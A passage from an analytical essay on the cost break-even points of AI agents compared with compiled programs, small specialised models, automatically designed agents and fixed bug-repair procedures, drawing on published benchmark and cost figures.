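Sixteen of the 400 programs failed an accuracy check before deployment, which raises the break-even point only slightly, to about 18. Variety matters much more, because compiling saves tokens only when the same kind of request returns. If 400 kinds of request came up once each, writing a program for every one would take 3.84 million tokens, while answering them directly would take about 221,000.

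Trooskens and colleagues estimate that handling a million requests a month costs $555 in total with the program and $22,000 with direct use of the model, or 40 times as much. They assume prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At the $5 and $25 used in earlier examples, the ratio falls to about 15. More importantly, they leave the work of the person who specifies the task out of their break-even point. They acknowledge that specifying a task accurately remains a fundamental problem and often takes several attempts.

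The estimated saving is larger for web tasks. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) considers collecting five facts about each of 500 businesses from their web profiles. An agent that reads a 20,000-token page for every fact makes 2,500 model calls, which Chundru estimates would cost $150, or $15 if the agent reused most of what it had already read. Having a model write the instructions once costs between 0.2 and 9.2 cents, depending on the model. Chundru works for Selfotix, which develops web automation, and calculated the agent's costs without running one.

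The table adds $60 of human work, enough for perhaps an hour or two of specifying and checking, to each break-even point.

| Task | Cost per use of the model | Break-even, model costs only | Break-even with $60 of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (Trooskens and colleagues) | about 0.7 cents | about 17 uses | about 8,400 uses |
| Web profiles (Chundru) | 30 cents | first profile | about 200 profiles |
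| Web profiles with reuse (Chundru) | 3 cents | about 3 profiles | about 2,000 profiles |

Human time therefore matters far more than tokens. A company with a million requests a month would still recover the cost within hours, but an office worker with 50 requests a year probably never would, so the general model is cheaper for that worker.

Compiling also takes a capable model because, as with the cube, finding the method is the part that requires intelligence. In Chundru's early trials, the cheap models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku often failed to produce usable instructions. More capable models succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts at collecting data, 47 of 50 at identifying the technology behind a website and 8 of 10 at filling in forms. When the instructions ran, they gave the right result 95–98% of the time.

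Chundru's comparison assumes an agent that never notices it is repeating itself. A coding agent that has to collect 500 profiles can look at a few pages and then write a script to collect the rest. The agent itself then chooses between continuing page by page and writing a program, and one that judges costs well would often write the program.

### Tasks that need judgement

A fixed program is a poor choice when its author can't anticipate how the input will vary. Trooskens and colleagues also tested 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and badly scanned text. A program that used only fixed text patterns got 20.3% of key fields, such as the date and total, right, compared with 80.0% for the model. If correcting each wrong field takes 50 cents' worth of a clerk's time, the program is free to run but costs an average of about 40 cents per field in corrections. The model costs about 10 cents per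 field in corrections, plus the price of the call.

The researchers got better results when fixed code controlled the order of steps and called the model to read each invoice. This combination matched the model's 80.0% on key fields and got 80.4% of individual invoice items right, compared with the model's 74.5%. Its median time was also lower, at 2.7 seconds against 6.3, but slow retries on about a tenth of invoices raised its average to 10.3 seconds. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu et al., 2025) proposes a similar division, in which code determines the workflow and a model reasons only within set steps.

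This design incurs the cost of reading for every invoice but the cost of planning only once. It suits work where the steps stay the same but the documents differ. An agent that makes a new plan each time is worth the extra expense only if the steps are unpredictable.

### Learning which tasks repeat

A company may not know in advance which tasks will recur. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud-network division uses an agent to find out. The agent investigates each new kind of network fault, with human approval for any change it makes, and the system records its steps. Once at least ten runs have succeeded and at least 90% of them have followed the same sequence, the system can turn the steps into a hybrid program that calls a model only to interpret information. After another 50 successful runs and a human review, it can replace the remaining model calls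 with fixed rules.

An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a hybrid run uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a fixed program uses none. At the start, the agent handled essentially every incident. Eight months later, fixed programs handled about 45%, hybrids 30%, and the agent 25%. The cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents had roughly doubled, so the total bill fell by at least 40%.

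The shift to kinds of run that use fewer tokens could explain the whole fall. At the midpoint of each range, the average incident would drop by 72%, from 30,000 tokens to 8,400. Malik cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, and cheaper models could have had a similar effect. The cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 82% in eight months at the rate Roodman found, but Microsoft would have benefited only if it had switched models.

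Most of the saving comes from switching from an agent to a hybrid. At the earlier rate of 60 cents per 72,000 tokens, an agent run in the middle of Malik's range costs 25 cents and a hybrid run costs 2.5 cents. Removing the remaining model calls saves only another 2.5 cents per run, so a $60 human review takes 2,400 more runs to pay for itself. Speed and predictability may justify removing those calls sooner, since a fixed program finishes in milliseconds and does the same thing each time.

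The agent still handles faults that occur fewer than ten times. Malik expects less benefit where most incidents are new, which is consistent with the formula for variety and repetition.

A repeated task can also change without warning. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed program could no longer read it. The system went back to the hybrid, whose model could handle the new format, and restored a fixed program after a series of successful runs. The break-even point therefore depends on the number of runs between such changes. If each change leads to another $60 of human work and the fixed program saves 2.5 cents a run, the program has to last 2,400 runs to be worth restoring. Keeping the agent available also costs less than it once would have, because its operator pays for the model only when using it.

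In a comment to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky had proposed a similar way of building trust. People would examine an AI's plans, carry out the good ones by other means and allow more automation once the plans had proved reliable. Yudkowsky objected that people might not be able to understand the plans or the model of the world behind them. Malik's procedure partly avoids this difficulty because the reviewer only has to approve a short program for one kind of fault. An engineer can read the program and doesn't need to understand how the agent found it.

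### Small specialised models

Some recurring tasks need more judgement than fixed code can supply but far less than a leading model has. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models should handle most of the calls that agents make. It defines small models as those that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer. It estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

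Belcak and colleagues' method resembles Malik's, but it produces a trained model instead of a program. A company records the calls its agents make to a large model, removes private information and sorts the calls into recurring kinds of task. It then trains a small model on examples of each kind and sends later calls to that model, keeping the large model for unusual requests. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over 40–70% of the calls in three existing agent systems.

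Those percentages are the authors' judgements. They didn't replace the calls and measure the results. They work mainly at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run models of every size and publishes small models of its own. They discuss two objections: large models may keep an advantage even on narrow tasks because they understand language better in general, and a provider that serves millions of customers can keep its chips busier than a company that runs its own small model.

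Preparation and errors can also cancel the saving. Suppose a call costs 1 cent with a large model and 0.1 cents with a small one that costs $2,000 to prepare. If both are equally reliable, the small model breaks even after about 222,000 calls. But if it makes mistakes on 5% more calls, and each mistake costs 20 cents to fix, the mistakes add 1 cent per call. That is more than the 0.9 cents saved, so the small model never breaks even. If prices fall, a general model may also become as cheap as the small one before the small one has paid for itself.

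The case for small models is therefore strongest for simple, frequent tasks whose results a computer can check. This fits what Erol and colleagues found for small models without special training.

### Designing proteins

General and specialised models can also work on the same task. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models. A general model could plan the work and write the code, while the specialised models supply the proteins' sequences or choose which candidates to test.

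In 2012, Yudkowsky used protein design as an example of advice that people would have to take on faith. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, he argued, people couldn't confirm by their own reasoning that the protein would fold as predicted. But even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind a design, a laboratory can at least test whether the protein binds to its target, which is often the first thing a protein drug has to do. A general model can therefore be useful here without acting as an agent outside the computer.

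The test also changes which costs matter. Suppose one design in ten binds to its target, so a laboratory has to make and test about ten designs for each success. If each test costs $200, a success costs about $2,000. A specialised model that doubled the success rate by choosing better candidates would save about $1,000 per success, so it would be worth using even if it cost several hundred dollars per success to run.

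## Agents designed by other agents: a measured break-even point

The programs in the previous section mostly replaced a model, but an AI system can also write a program that calls a model several times per question, for instance to draft, criticise and revise an answer. Researchers call such a program an agent even when it always makes its calls in the same order. Several groups have had AI systems design these agents and have published enough cost data to test the break-even formula.

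### Thirty designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced the method that later work builds on. A capable model, GPT-4, designs agents that run on a cheaper one, GPT-3.5. The designer starts with an archive of hand-made agents and their scores, and a framework of under 100 lines of code that provides basics such as calling a model. It describes a new idea in words, writes it as code and reviews the draft twice. The system then runs the new agent on practice questions, and the designer can try up to five times to fix code that fails. The system adds the agent and its score to the archive and repeats the cycle, usually for 30 rounds.

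The resulting agents can be elaborate. The best one for ARC, a set of grid-pattern puzzles, writes up to five candidate solutions, collects four critiques of each, revises each solution three times, and then writes a final answer based on the best three. That takes up to 41 model calls per puzzle, while a plain prompt takes one.

On school mathematics, the best agent designed by another agent got 53.4% of questions right, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-made agent. On reading comprehension, the scores were 79.4 and 65.8. The gains on general knowledge and graduate-level science were only three or four points, within the margin of error. A full run cost about $300, or $500 for the ARC benchmark, mostly for testing the designs. Hu and colleagues selected agents for accuracy alone and left cost to future work.

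### 15,000 questions

El and colleagues repeated the experiment with the costs included. They used the same four question sets:

- DROP, which asks for facts and simple calculations from a passage of text and gives partial credit
- MGSM, school mathematics problems in several languages
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions

GPT-4o designed the agents, which ran on GPT-3.5. El and colleagues averaged the results of three design runs, each of which produced 30 designs. They tested each design on 128 practice questions and the best design on 200 new ones. For GPQA, they tested each design five times on 32 practice questions and used 160 new questions for the best design.

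The designer began with seven hand-made agents. One asks the model to reason step by step. The others take a majority vote over several answers, criticize and revise their own answer, hold a debate between copies of the model, combine deliberately different answers, send the question to a suitable "expert", or consider the relevant principles first.

El and colleagues also varied which earlier agents they showed the designer. The cumulative method, which Hu and colleagues had used, showed it every previous design. The parallel method showed it only the seven hand-made agents, so each design was a fresh attempt. The evolutionary method showed it the seven best agents so far. The table shows the scores on new questions. The last column is the parallel score divided by the hand-made score, which gives the most extra running cost that the improvement could justify, before any design cost.

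| Question set | Best hand-made agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary | Extra running cost the parallel gain can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 12% |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 | 35% |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 8% |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 | 4% |

A designer given all its earlier designs did worse on average than one given none. Its prompt grew with every design, which made designing more expensive, and its agents were also the most expensive to run. The parallel method produced the cheapest designed agents, but even these cost more on average than the hand-made ones.

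The agent designed with the parallel method became cheaper per correct answer after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. It never did on MGSM or GPQA, and no agent from the other two methods broke even on any dataset.

A rough calculation shows what breaking even at 15,000 questions requires. Testing 30 designs on 128 questions each takes 3,840 trials. If each trial costs 1 cent, design costs $38.40, excluding the GPT-4o charges for writing the code. If the winning DROP agent also costs 1 cent per question, the total after 15,000 questions is $188.40 for 10,890 correct answers, or 1.73 cents each. The best hand-made agent has the same cost per correct answer if it costs 1.12 cents per question, which is more than the 1 cent it costs to run the designed agent.

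| Hand-made agent's cost per question | Designed agent's break-even point |
|---|---|
| 1.12 cents | about 15,000 questions |
| 1.00 cent | about 32,000 questions |
| 0.95 cents | about 60,000 questions |
| 0.89 cents | none |

The score is also uncertain, because the parallel method's DROP results varied between runs by 7.8 points, as much as the gain itself. If the true gain were half as large and both agents cost 1 cent per question, the break-even point would double to about 64,000 questions. The 15,000 figure is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

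### A better score at a higher price

The agent designed for MGSM never broke even, although MGSM had the largest improvement of the four sets. The agent got 35% more questions right than the best hand-made agent, so it could have cost up to 35% more per question to run without costing more per correct answer. It must have cost more than that, which left no saving to pay for its design.

The comparison may still favor the designed agents, because El and colleagues compared them with the hand-made agent that scored highest, which is not necessarily the cheapest per correct answer. In Hu and colleagues' results on MMLU, a single prompt to reason step by step scored 65.4%. The best hand-made agent, which generates five answers and combines them, scored 65.9%, and the best designed agent scored 69.6%. To match the single prompt's cost per correct answer, the designed agent could cost only 6%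 more per question. Making two calls of similar length would already double the cost, so a break-even point of 15,000 questions could easily disappear.

However, cost per correct answer undervalues a more accurate agent for someone who needs particular questions answered, because it treats correct answers as interchangeable. A cheap method can look better by answering only the easy questions. Suppose the hand-made MGSM agent costs 1 cent per question, the designed one costs 2 cents, and design costs $38.40. Over 1,000 questions, the designed agent costs $48.40 more and gives 134 more correct answers, or about 36 cents for each extra one. It never breaks even on cost per correct answer, but it is worth building if each extra correct answer is worth more than that and asking the hand-made agent again wouldn't produce it.

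### Paying for tests

Most of the design cost goes to testing the agents. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) reports $3,667 for running agents on tasks and $256 for the models that analysed the results and wrote the changes. Using cheaper models to design the agents would therefore save little. Testing each design on fewer questions would save much more, but it would make a good design harder to recognise.

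Even with 128 questions, the score of an agent that gets about two-thirds of them right has a standard error of about four points, nearly the whole gain on MMLU. Picking the highest of 30 scores also tends to favour lucky designs. The MMLU agents that the parallel method selected averaged 76.3% on the practice questions but only 67.8% on new ones. *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) finds that giving existing design methods a larger pool of tasks does not consistently lead to better agents.

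A model can also design agents from a description of the task, without running trials. In *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025), a model lists the roles a type of task needs, the stages of the work and the conditions for moving between stages, including going back to fix an earlier mistake. A model then merges overlapping stages. The design for software development took 5,378 tokens, or about 4 cents at the earlier rate of 60 cents per 72,000 tokens.

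Zhang and colleagues compared MetaAgent with AutoAgents, a system that designs a new team of agents for every task. On six software tasks, AutoAgents used about 3,300 tokens per task for design and 5,400 for the work itself. After its one-time design, MetaAgent's team used about 7,100 tokens per task, roughly 1,650 fewer than AutoAgents. By the fourth task, it had saved more tokens than its design had used. On five machine-learning tasks, MetaAgent also used fewer tokens than AutoAgents for the work itself, and it broke even on the second task.

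These break-even points are thousands of times lower than El and colleagues' figure, partly because the design uses so few tokens and partly because the alternative repeats the design work for every task. They are based on tokens per task attempted, and allowing for quality would favour MetaAgent even more, because its software passed 85% of the checks and AutoAgents' passed 20%. But AutoAgents was a weak competitor that could not use feedback from running its code, and it scored zero on every machine-learning task. Data Interpreter, a system that people designed for machine learning, scored slightly higher than MetaAgent on those tasks (0.86 against 0.83), but the token comparison leaves it out. The results support designing once for a type of task over designing for each case, but they don't show that a designed team uses fewer tokens than a good existing agent.

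Tian, Yao and Cui (2026), in *QueenBee*, do test their designs, but on far fewer tasks. Their system designs how a team of models communicates when each model holds part of the information needed. It records what went wrong in each design, what change the designer tried and whether the change helped, then retrieves only the entries relevant to the next attempt. This selective memory may avoid the cumulative method's problem. With five team members running on a DeepSeek model, the designed program scored 83.3%, compared with 78.3% for a random search on the same budget and 72.9% for the best fixed way of communicating.

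Each search was limited to 80 task runs, compared with 3,840 trials in the DROP example. The designed program breaks even after about 560 tasks if it costs as much per task as the best fixed method and the designer's own charges are small. But Tian and colleagues compared only ways of organising a team. A single model might need no communication or design if it could be given all the information.

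### Stronger models

GPT-3.5 was already old when El and colleagues used it, and GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models. A better designer might produce better agents, but a better model inside the agent may benefit less from the design.

In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents from early 2026 had 12 or 24 hours to design an agent for one of five areas, such as contest mathematics or command-line tasks. The new agent had to run on a fixed smaller model. Only 5 of the 39 combinations of designer and area beat the human-made baseline on average. The clearest success was the command-line agent designed by Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 39.3% against the baseline's 32.6%. With that gain, the agent could cost about 20% more to run than the baseline and still match its cost per solved task.

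The designers were also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's three agents for science questions scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. The standard deviation was above ten points for a third of the combinations, but no higher than about five for any human-made baseline. If it takes three designs to be reasonably sure of a good one, the fixed cost triples, and so does the break-even point.

The best designs were simple. For reasoning questions, they ran the model several times in parallel and took a majority vote, sometimes with varied prompts or code to check a calculation. For command-line work, they used a short loop with a few tools and one reminder to check the result. Hu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2024, when an agent with a simpler feedback mechanism did best after they moved their designs to stronger models. If a simple design is usually enough, a person can write it in an afternoon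 or download it, and an expensive search can add little.

The better a model already does on a task, the less room an agent has to improve on it. If a direct method succeeds 95% of the time, even a perfect agent can cost only about 5% more per question and still break even. If the direct method succeeds 30% of the time, a perfect agent can cost more than three times as much. Automated design is therefore most likely to save money on tasks that current models often fail.

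In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks with GPT-5.4. They applied four design methods to two existing agents, using 97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks. Each agent attempted every task eight times. Of the 16 redesigned agents, 11 succeeded more often than the originals, but 8 of those 11 cost more per attempt. All 16 also failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original had completed at least once. One raised its average success rate by 5.2 points but had ten such failures. A company that relies on those ten tasks would have to keep the old agent as well or do those tasks another way.

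An agent that costs more per attempt can cost less overall. One redesigned banking agent raised the average success rate from 27.4% to 32.9%. Within four attempts it solved 56.7% of the tasks at least once, while the original solved 54.6% in eight attempts and cost more in total. The redesigned agent is therefore cheaper to run for someone who can recognise a correct result and stop, but without that ability the only gain is the higher average success rate.

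### Keeping experience from earlier tasks

An agent can save notes as it works and consult them on later tasks, which avoids the cost of a separate design run. The fixed cost is then close to zero, but reading the notes adds to the cost of every later task. At $5 per million input tokens, a 1,000-token note adds half a cent to each call, or 25 cents to a task of 50 calls if the provider gives no discount for repeated text. The note saves money only if it cuts the task's other costs by more than that.

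*AgentStream* (2026) found that the saving from stored experience depends heavily on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ReasoningBank method cut the cost per task to 64% of the cost without stored experience and improved performance by 2.3%. With GPT-5.4, the same method cut the cost only to 92% and made performance worse. The one method that improved GPT-5.4's performance, by 3.2%, raised the cost to 577% of the baseline, so the agent would have to succeed nearly six times as often to lower its cost per success. These figures come from a single evaluation, so the small changes in performance are uncertain, but the nearly sixfold rise in cost is unlikely to be chance.

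Whether notes save work also depends on how well they match the task. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) compared several methods across six combinations of agent program and model, counting the turns an agent took. When a saved procedure suited the new task, the agent could skip its early exploration. A poor match added reading without removing any work. One method, Anchor, reduced turns by up to 8.8% in four of the six combinations, but increased them by 7.6% to 32.7% with the model Gemma-4-31B. Another method, Memento, took 39.4% more turns in one combination, even on the tasks it solved.

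Few developers publish enough information to calculate when such a change pays for itself. *AgentEvolver* (2026) gives essentially the same break-even formula as before. Its developers measured a difference in time per use but declined to state a break-even point, because they knew neither the full development cost nor how often anyone would use the result. They also warn that maintenance, a change in the work or a loss of earlier abilities can change the calculation. A design that needs 15,000 uses to break even won't recover its cost if a new model makes it obsolete after 5,000.

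### One kind of question at a time

El and colleagues' agents were specialised: each answered one kind of question, and none had to act in the world or handle a task its designer hadn't seen examples of. They correspond to the dedicated tools in the earlier comparison of variety and repetition, so their high break-even points are much stronger evidence against building a new tool for a small job than against using a general agent that already exists.

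An agent designed for one task can sometimes be used for another. Hu and colleagues tested their three best mathematics agents, unchanged, on reading comprehension. The agents scored between 70.4 and 71.9, above the best hand-made agent at 65.8 but below the agent designed for reading at 79.4. Someone who already has a mathematics agent can therefore use it for reading and save the $300 cost of designing a second agent, but will lose at least 7.5 points. If running costs are equal, the second design costs about $4 per extra correct answer over 1,000 reading questions, and 4 cents over 100,000. On MMLU, the transferred agents scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, no clear improvement on the best hand-made agent's 65.9%.

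Designing one agent for a wide range of tasks from the start can be harder. *HarnessX* (2026) describes 15 rounds of redesign for GAIA, a varied set of questions for AI assistants, using GPT-5.4. The search for one agent to handle every question used 143.7 million tokens, worth about $1,200 at the earlier rate, and never improved on the starting agent. Its success rate fell to 49.5% by the end, because changes that helped with some questions harmed others. Keeping separate versions for different groups of questions, and testing each change only on the group it was meant for, made the search cheaper and more successful. It used 107.8 million tokens, or about $900, and finished at 87.4%, a gain of 13.6% over the start.

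## Repairing software bugs: a fixed procedure against an agent

A bug report gives an agent less to work with than an exam question, which states the whole problem at the start. The report describes what went wrong for a user, but the cause may lie anywhere in thousands of lines of code. Whoever repairs the bug often has to see the result of one test before deciding what to look at next. Among bounded tasks, a general agent should be most likely to justify its cost on one like this, where nobody can list the steps in advance.

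SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real reports on 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a report and the project's code, and returns a patch, a set of changes to that code. Hidden tests determine whether the patch works. Most of the 2024 results below use SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 problems. Later results use SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that human reviewers judged clear and solvable.

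### Two designs

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixed procedure in which the model never decides what happens next. The procedure locates the fault, writes repairs and selects one. First, a model is given the bug report and a list of the project's files, and it picks the files that look suspicious. A separate search adds files whose code resembles the report. The model then gets an outline of the top three files, picks the relevant parts, reads them in full and names the places to edit. The procedure samples four sets of places, and the model writes ten patches for each, making 40. The procedure keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, runs them against a test the model wrote to reproduce the bug, and submits the most common of the patches that remain.

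SWE-agent, from the SWE-bench team, instead lets the model choose the order of steps. It gives the model commands for viewing files, editing them and running code. The model picks a command, receives the result and then picks another.

This freedom is valuable when each result changes what to do next. Suppose a repair takes five observations, each with three possible results that call for different responses. A fixed procedure that prepared for every case would need 3^5 = 243 branches, while an agent follows one path and makes five choices. Agentless prepares for very few such cases. When the model chose from the list of files alone, it included the right ones for only 79% of bugs, and no later phase looks for others. The tests it wrote were even less reliable, since only 94 of the 213 that reproduced the reported bug passed after the correct repair.

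### Results in 2024

Agentless nevertheless repaired more bugs than any open-source agent of the time. The last column divides the cost per attempt by the success rate.

| Method | Model | Bugs repaired | Cost per attempt | Cost per repaired bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 | $13.80 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.04 |
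| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 | $4.28 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |

With the same model, SWE-agent cost six times as much per repaired bug as Agentless because it used about 498,000 tokens per bug, compared with 78,000 for Agentless. Letting a model choose its steps was not expensive in itself, since Moatless, an agent with tools for searching code, cost only about a quarter as much per repaired bug as Agentless. Agentless was still the better buy for most users, since it repaired 22 more of the 300 bugs than Moatless for an extra $168, or $7.64 per additional repair. Some closed commercial products had higher success rates, up to 43%, but most did not publish their costs.

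Xia and colleagues avoided agents because models misused their tools, strayed from the task over 30 or 40 turns, and failed to discard misleading information. One early mistake could therefore spoil every later step. These are weaknesses of the models available in 2024, and a better model might not have them.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared three elaborate coding agents with much simpler methods on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method, called warming, asked GPT-4 for a program up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the program passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Another simple method, which started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive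 ones only after a failure, also did well.

HumanEval problems leave little to explore, because the prompt describes the whole task. The simple methods also need tests that show when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and reflection might help more on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. Their warning still applies there: an agent's success is little evidence of its design's value unless somebody has also tried spending the same money on retries.

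### A very short agent

By 2026 an agent program could be simple. SWE-agent's developers also wrote mini-SWE-agent, whose central loop takes about 100 lines of Python, according to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The model writes a command for the computer's ordinary command line, and the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and repeats the cycle. It has no special tools for searching or editing. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, put the whole program at about 9,000 lines, so the 100 lines cover only the loop. But anyone can download the rest, so the user's fixed cost is close to zero.

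Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results for dozens of models in this same program, as of September 2026.

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Bugs repaired | Cost per attempt | Cost per repaired bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | $1.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.0% | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | $0.17 | $0.51 |
| Command A | 7.8% | $0.21 | $2.69 |

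The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports 2024-era results in which Agentless, using GPT-4o, repaired 38.8% of the same 500 bugs and SWE-agent, using the same model, repaired 23.2%. The largest recent gains came on difficult bugs. Of the 42 that reviewers expected to take a programmer one to four hours, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 40%, Claude Opus 5 repaired 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired all of them.

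These scores probably overstate the agents' ability somewhat. The bugs and their repairs have been public for years, so a model may have seen some of the repairs in training, and some incorrect patches pass the tests. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark because the best models have little room left to improve on it.

Cheaper repairs did not come from using fewer tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 764,000 tokens per bug, roughly ten times as many as Agentless, yet cost a seventh as much. Agentless paid about $9 per million tokens in 2024, while the DeepSeek agent paid about 13 cents. At that price, the tokens Agentless used would cost one cent per bug, and the fixed procedure would have the lower cost per success even if it repaired only 10% of bugs. (The true figure would be higher, because agents mostly reread text that providers discount, while Agentless writes many patches.)

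But a team usually wants every bug repaired, and a programmer has to deal with the ones the software misses. If each of those costs $75, the success rate matters far more than the price of the software, because the agent's extra nine cents per bug are worth paying as long as it repairs one more bug in every 800.

### Costs measured alike

Comparing costs between publications is risky, since each uses its own bugs, prices and accounting. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran different agents on common infrastructure and recorded the costs, which totaled about $40,000 for 21,730 runs with nine models. They also compared agents built for one benchmark with a generalist agent that used the same setup for several. On a sample of 50 bugs, the specialized SWE-agent beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons, but across three benchmarks the generalist cost less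 in 20 of 24.

According to the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, SWE-agent repaired 72% of the bugs for $463.90 and the generalist agent repaired 40% for $95.97, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high reasoning effort. SWE-agent cost $12.89 per repaired bug, compared with $4.80 for the generalist. Each of SWE-agent's 16 additional repairs cost $23.

The dollar figures are less reliable than they look because they ignore a discount SWE-agent uses, which providers give for text a model has already read. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the leaderboard's costs from its token records. Half of the published figures were about right or too low, but one run's cost fell from $489.29 to $41.76. In the Sonnet comparison, SWE-agent was cheaper per repair than the generalist if its true cost was less than about 37% of the published figure and the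 generalist's published figure was accurate.

Fifty bugs are also too few to tell many agents apart. In 40% of the pairs of runs that Srinivasan and Menzies compared, the difference in success was not statistically clear. After the recalculation, the highest-scoring run repaired 48 bugs for $170.78, and another repaired 41 for $34.16. Even that difference could have been due to chance, but if it was real, each additional repair cost about $19.50.

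With newer models, the program around the model has little effect on success but still affects the cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three agent programs on 642 harder tasks. The choice of program explained 0.3% of the variation in success, while the task explained 32%. Yet the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and half as many in another program, Pi. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 88.6% of bugs for $1.92 each in mini-SWE-agent, and 85.8% for 67 cents each in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent program.

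### Where fixed procedures still do well

None of these 2026 leaderboards includes a fixed procedure running on a leading model, so it is unclear how far Agentless would now trail on ordinary bugs. Fixed procedures and agents have been compared more directly on other tasks. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-written fixed procedures for 19 kinds of task with agent loops that had the same model and tools. The fixed procedures were generally cheaper and more accurate. On questions about company finances, the procedure got 75% right for 12 cents per hundred questions, while the agent got 32% right for 95 cents. The steps for answering these questions, finding the right figures and then calculating, are largely predictable.

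On puzzles about dates, however, the agent was more accurate, scoring 93% to the fixed procedure's 84%, though it cost about 1 cent a question rather than 0.3 cents. Unlike the agent, the fixed procedures also had an upfront cost in people's time, with each researcher handling one to three kinds of task over about six weeks. If the finance procedure took two weeks of work worth $6,000, the saving in model calls alone would cover that after about 720,000 questions.

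Mixed designs can keep much of the saving. *VulnResolver* (2026) starts with a fixed procedure, similar to Agentless, that repaired security flaws 48.8% of the time at 3 cents an attempt. Adding two agents that investigate the code around each flaw raised the success rate to 75.0% and the cost to 7 cents. The fixed procedure alone costs less per success, at 6 cents against almost 10. But each additional repair the agents make possible costs about 16 cents, which is trivial for a security flaw. SWE-agent cost 11 cents an attempt and repaired fewer flaws than the mixed design.

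More steps help an agent only while they bring in useful information. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 mini had a repair score of 28.5% with a limit of 10 steps, 42.7% with 20 and 40.8% with 30. Giving the 30-step version an automatic checker nearly halved its cost and cut the rate of newly introduced faults from 4.4% to 1.3%, though its repair score was slightly lower.

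### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues that agents will outperform systems limited to giving answers, even at thinking, because an agent can choose which computations to run and which data to collect. He compares this to a medical trial that checks its results along the way, which can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial must include. He also gives a short proof that an agent need never do worse, since it can match an answer-only system by not acting and do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act, and that it operates long enough to make up for what it loses while exploring.

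That assumption was wrong for bug repair in 2024. In SWE-agent, GPT-4o was free to follow much the same steps as Agentless and would probably have repaired more bugs if it had, but it did not choose them. On the finance questions, a newer model also failed to choose a good procedure that was available to it.

Agents' success rates in 2026 fit Gwern's prediction much better, but their use of computation does not. He expected agents to get better results with less computation, but they use far more. They also use a lot of it where they achieve least. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one. Srinivasan and Menzies found that attempts on the hardest bugs cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty bugs. Hard bugs justify more effort, but an agent that chose its computations well would also give up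 sooner on bugs it could not fix.

Gwern conceded that agents would be harder to implement and could need much more computation to train. Agents still need the extra training computation, but mini-SWE-agent shows that the program itself can now be very simple.

Choosing data doesn't always require an agent, either. Srinivasan and Menzies also looked for the cheapest way to pick a good agent from 34 candidates. Running every candidate on every bug cost about $5,400. A method called successive halving gives each candidate the same small budget, drops the worse half and repeats. It reached their target for a good choice after $354, compared with $756 for testing all candidates on randomly chosen bugs. These figures assume that the cost of each test is known beforehand, and the advantage shrinks when it isn't. Successive halving responds to results as they arrive, as Gwern recommends, but it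 is a fixed rule of a few lines. As with Clippy's hundred doors, uncertainty favours a general agent only when nobody can write down the right responses in advance.

### Uncertainty or training

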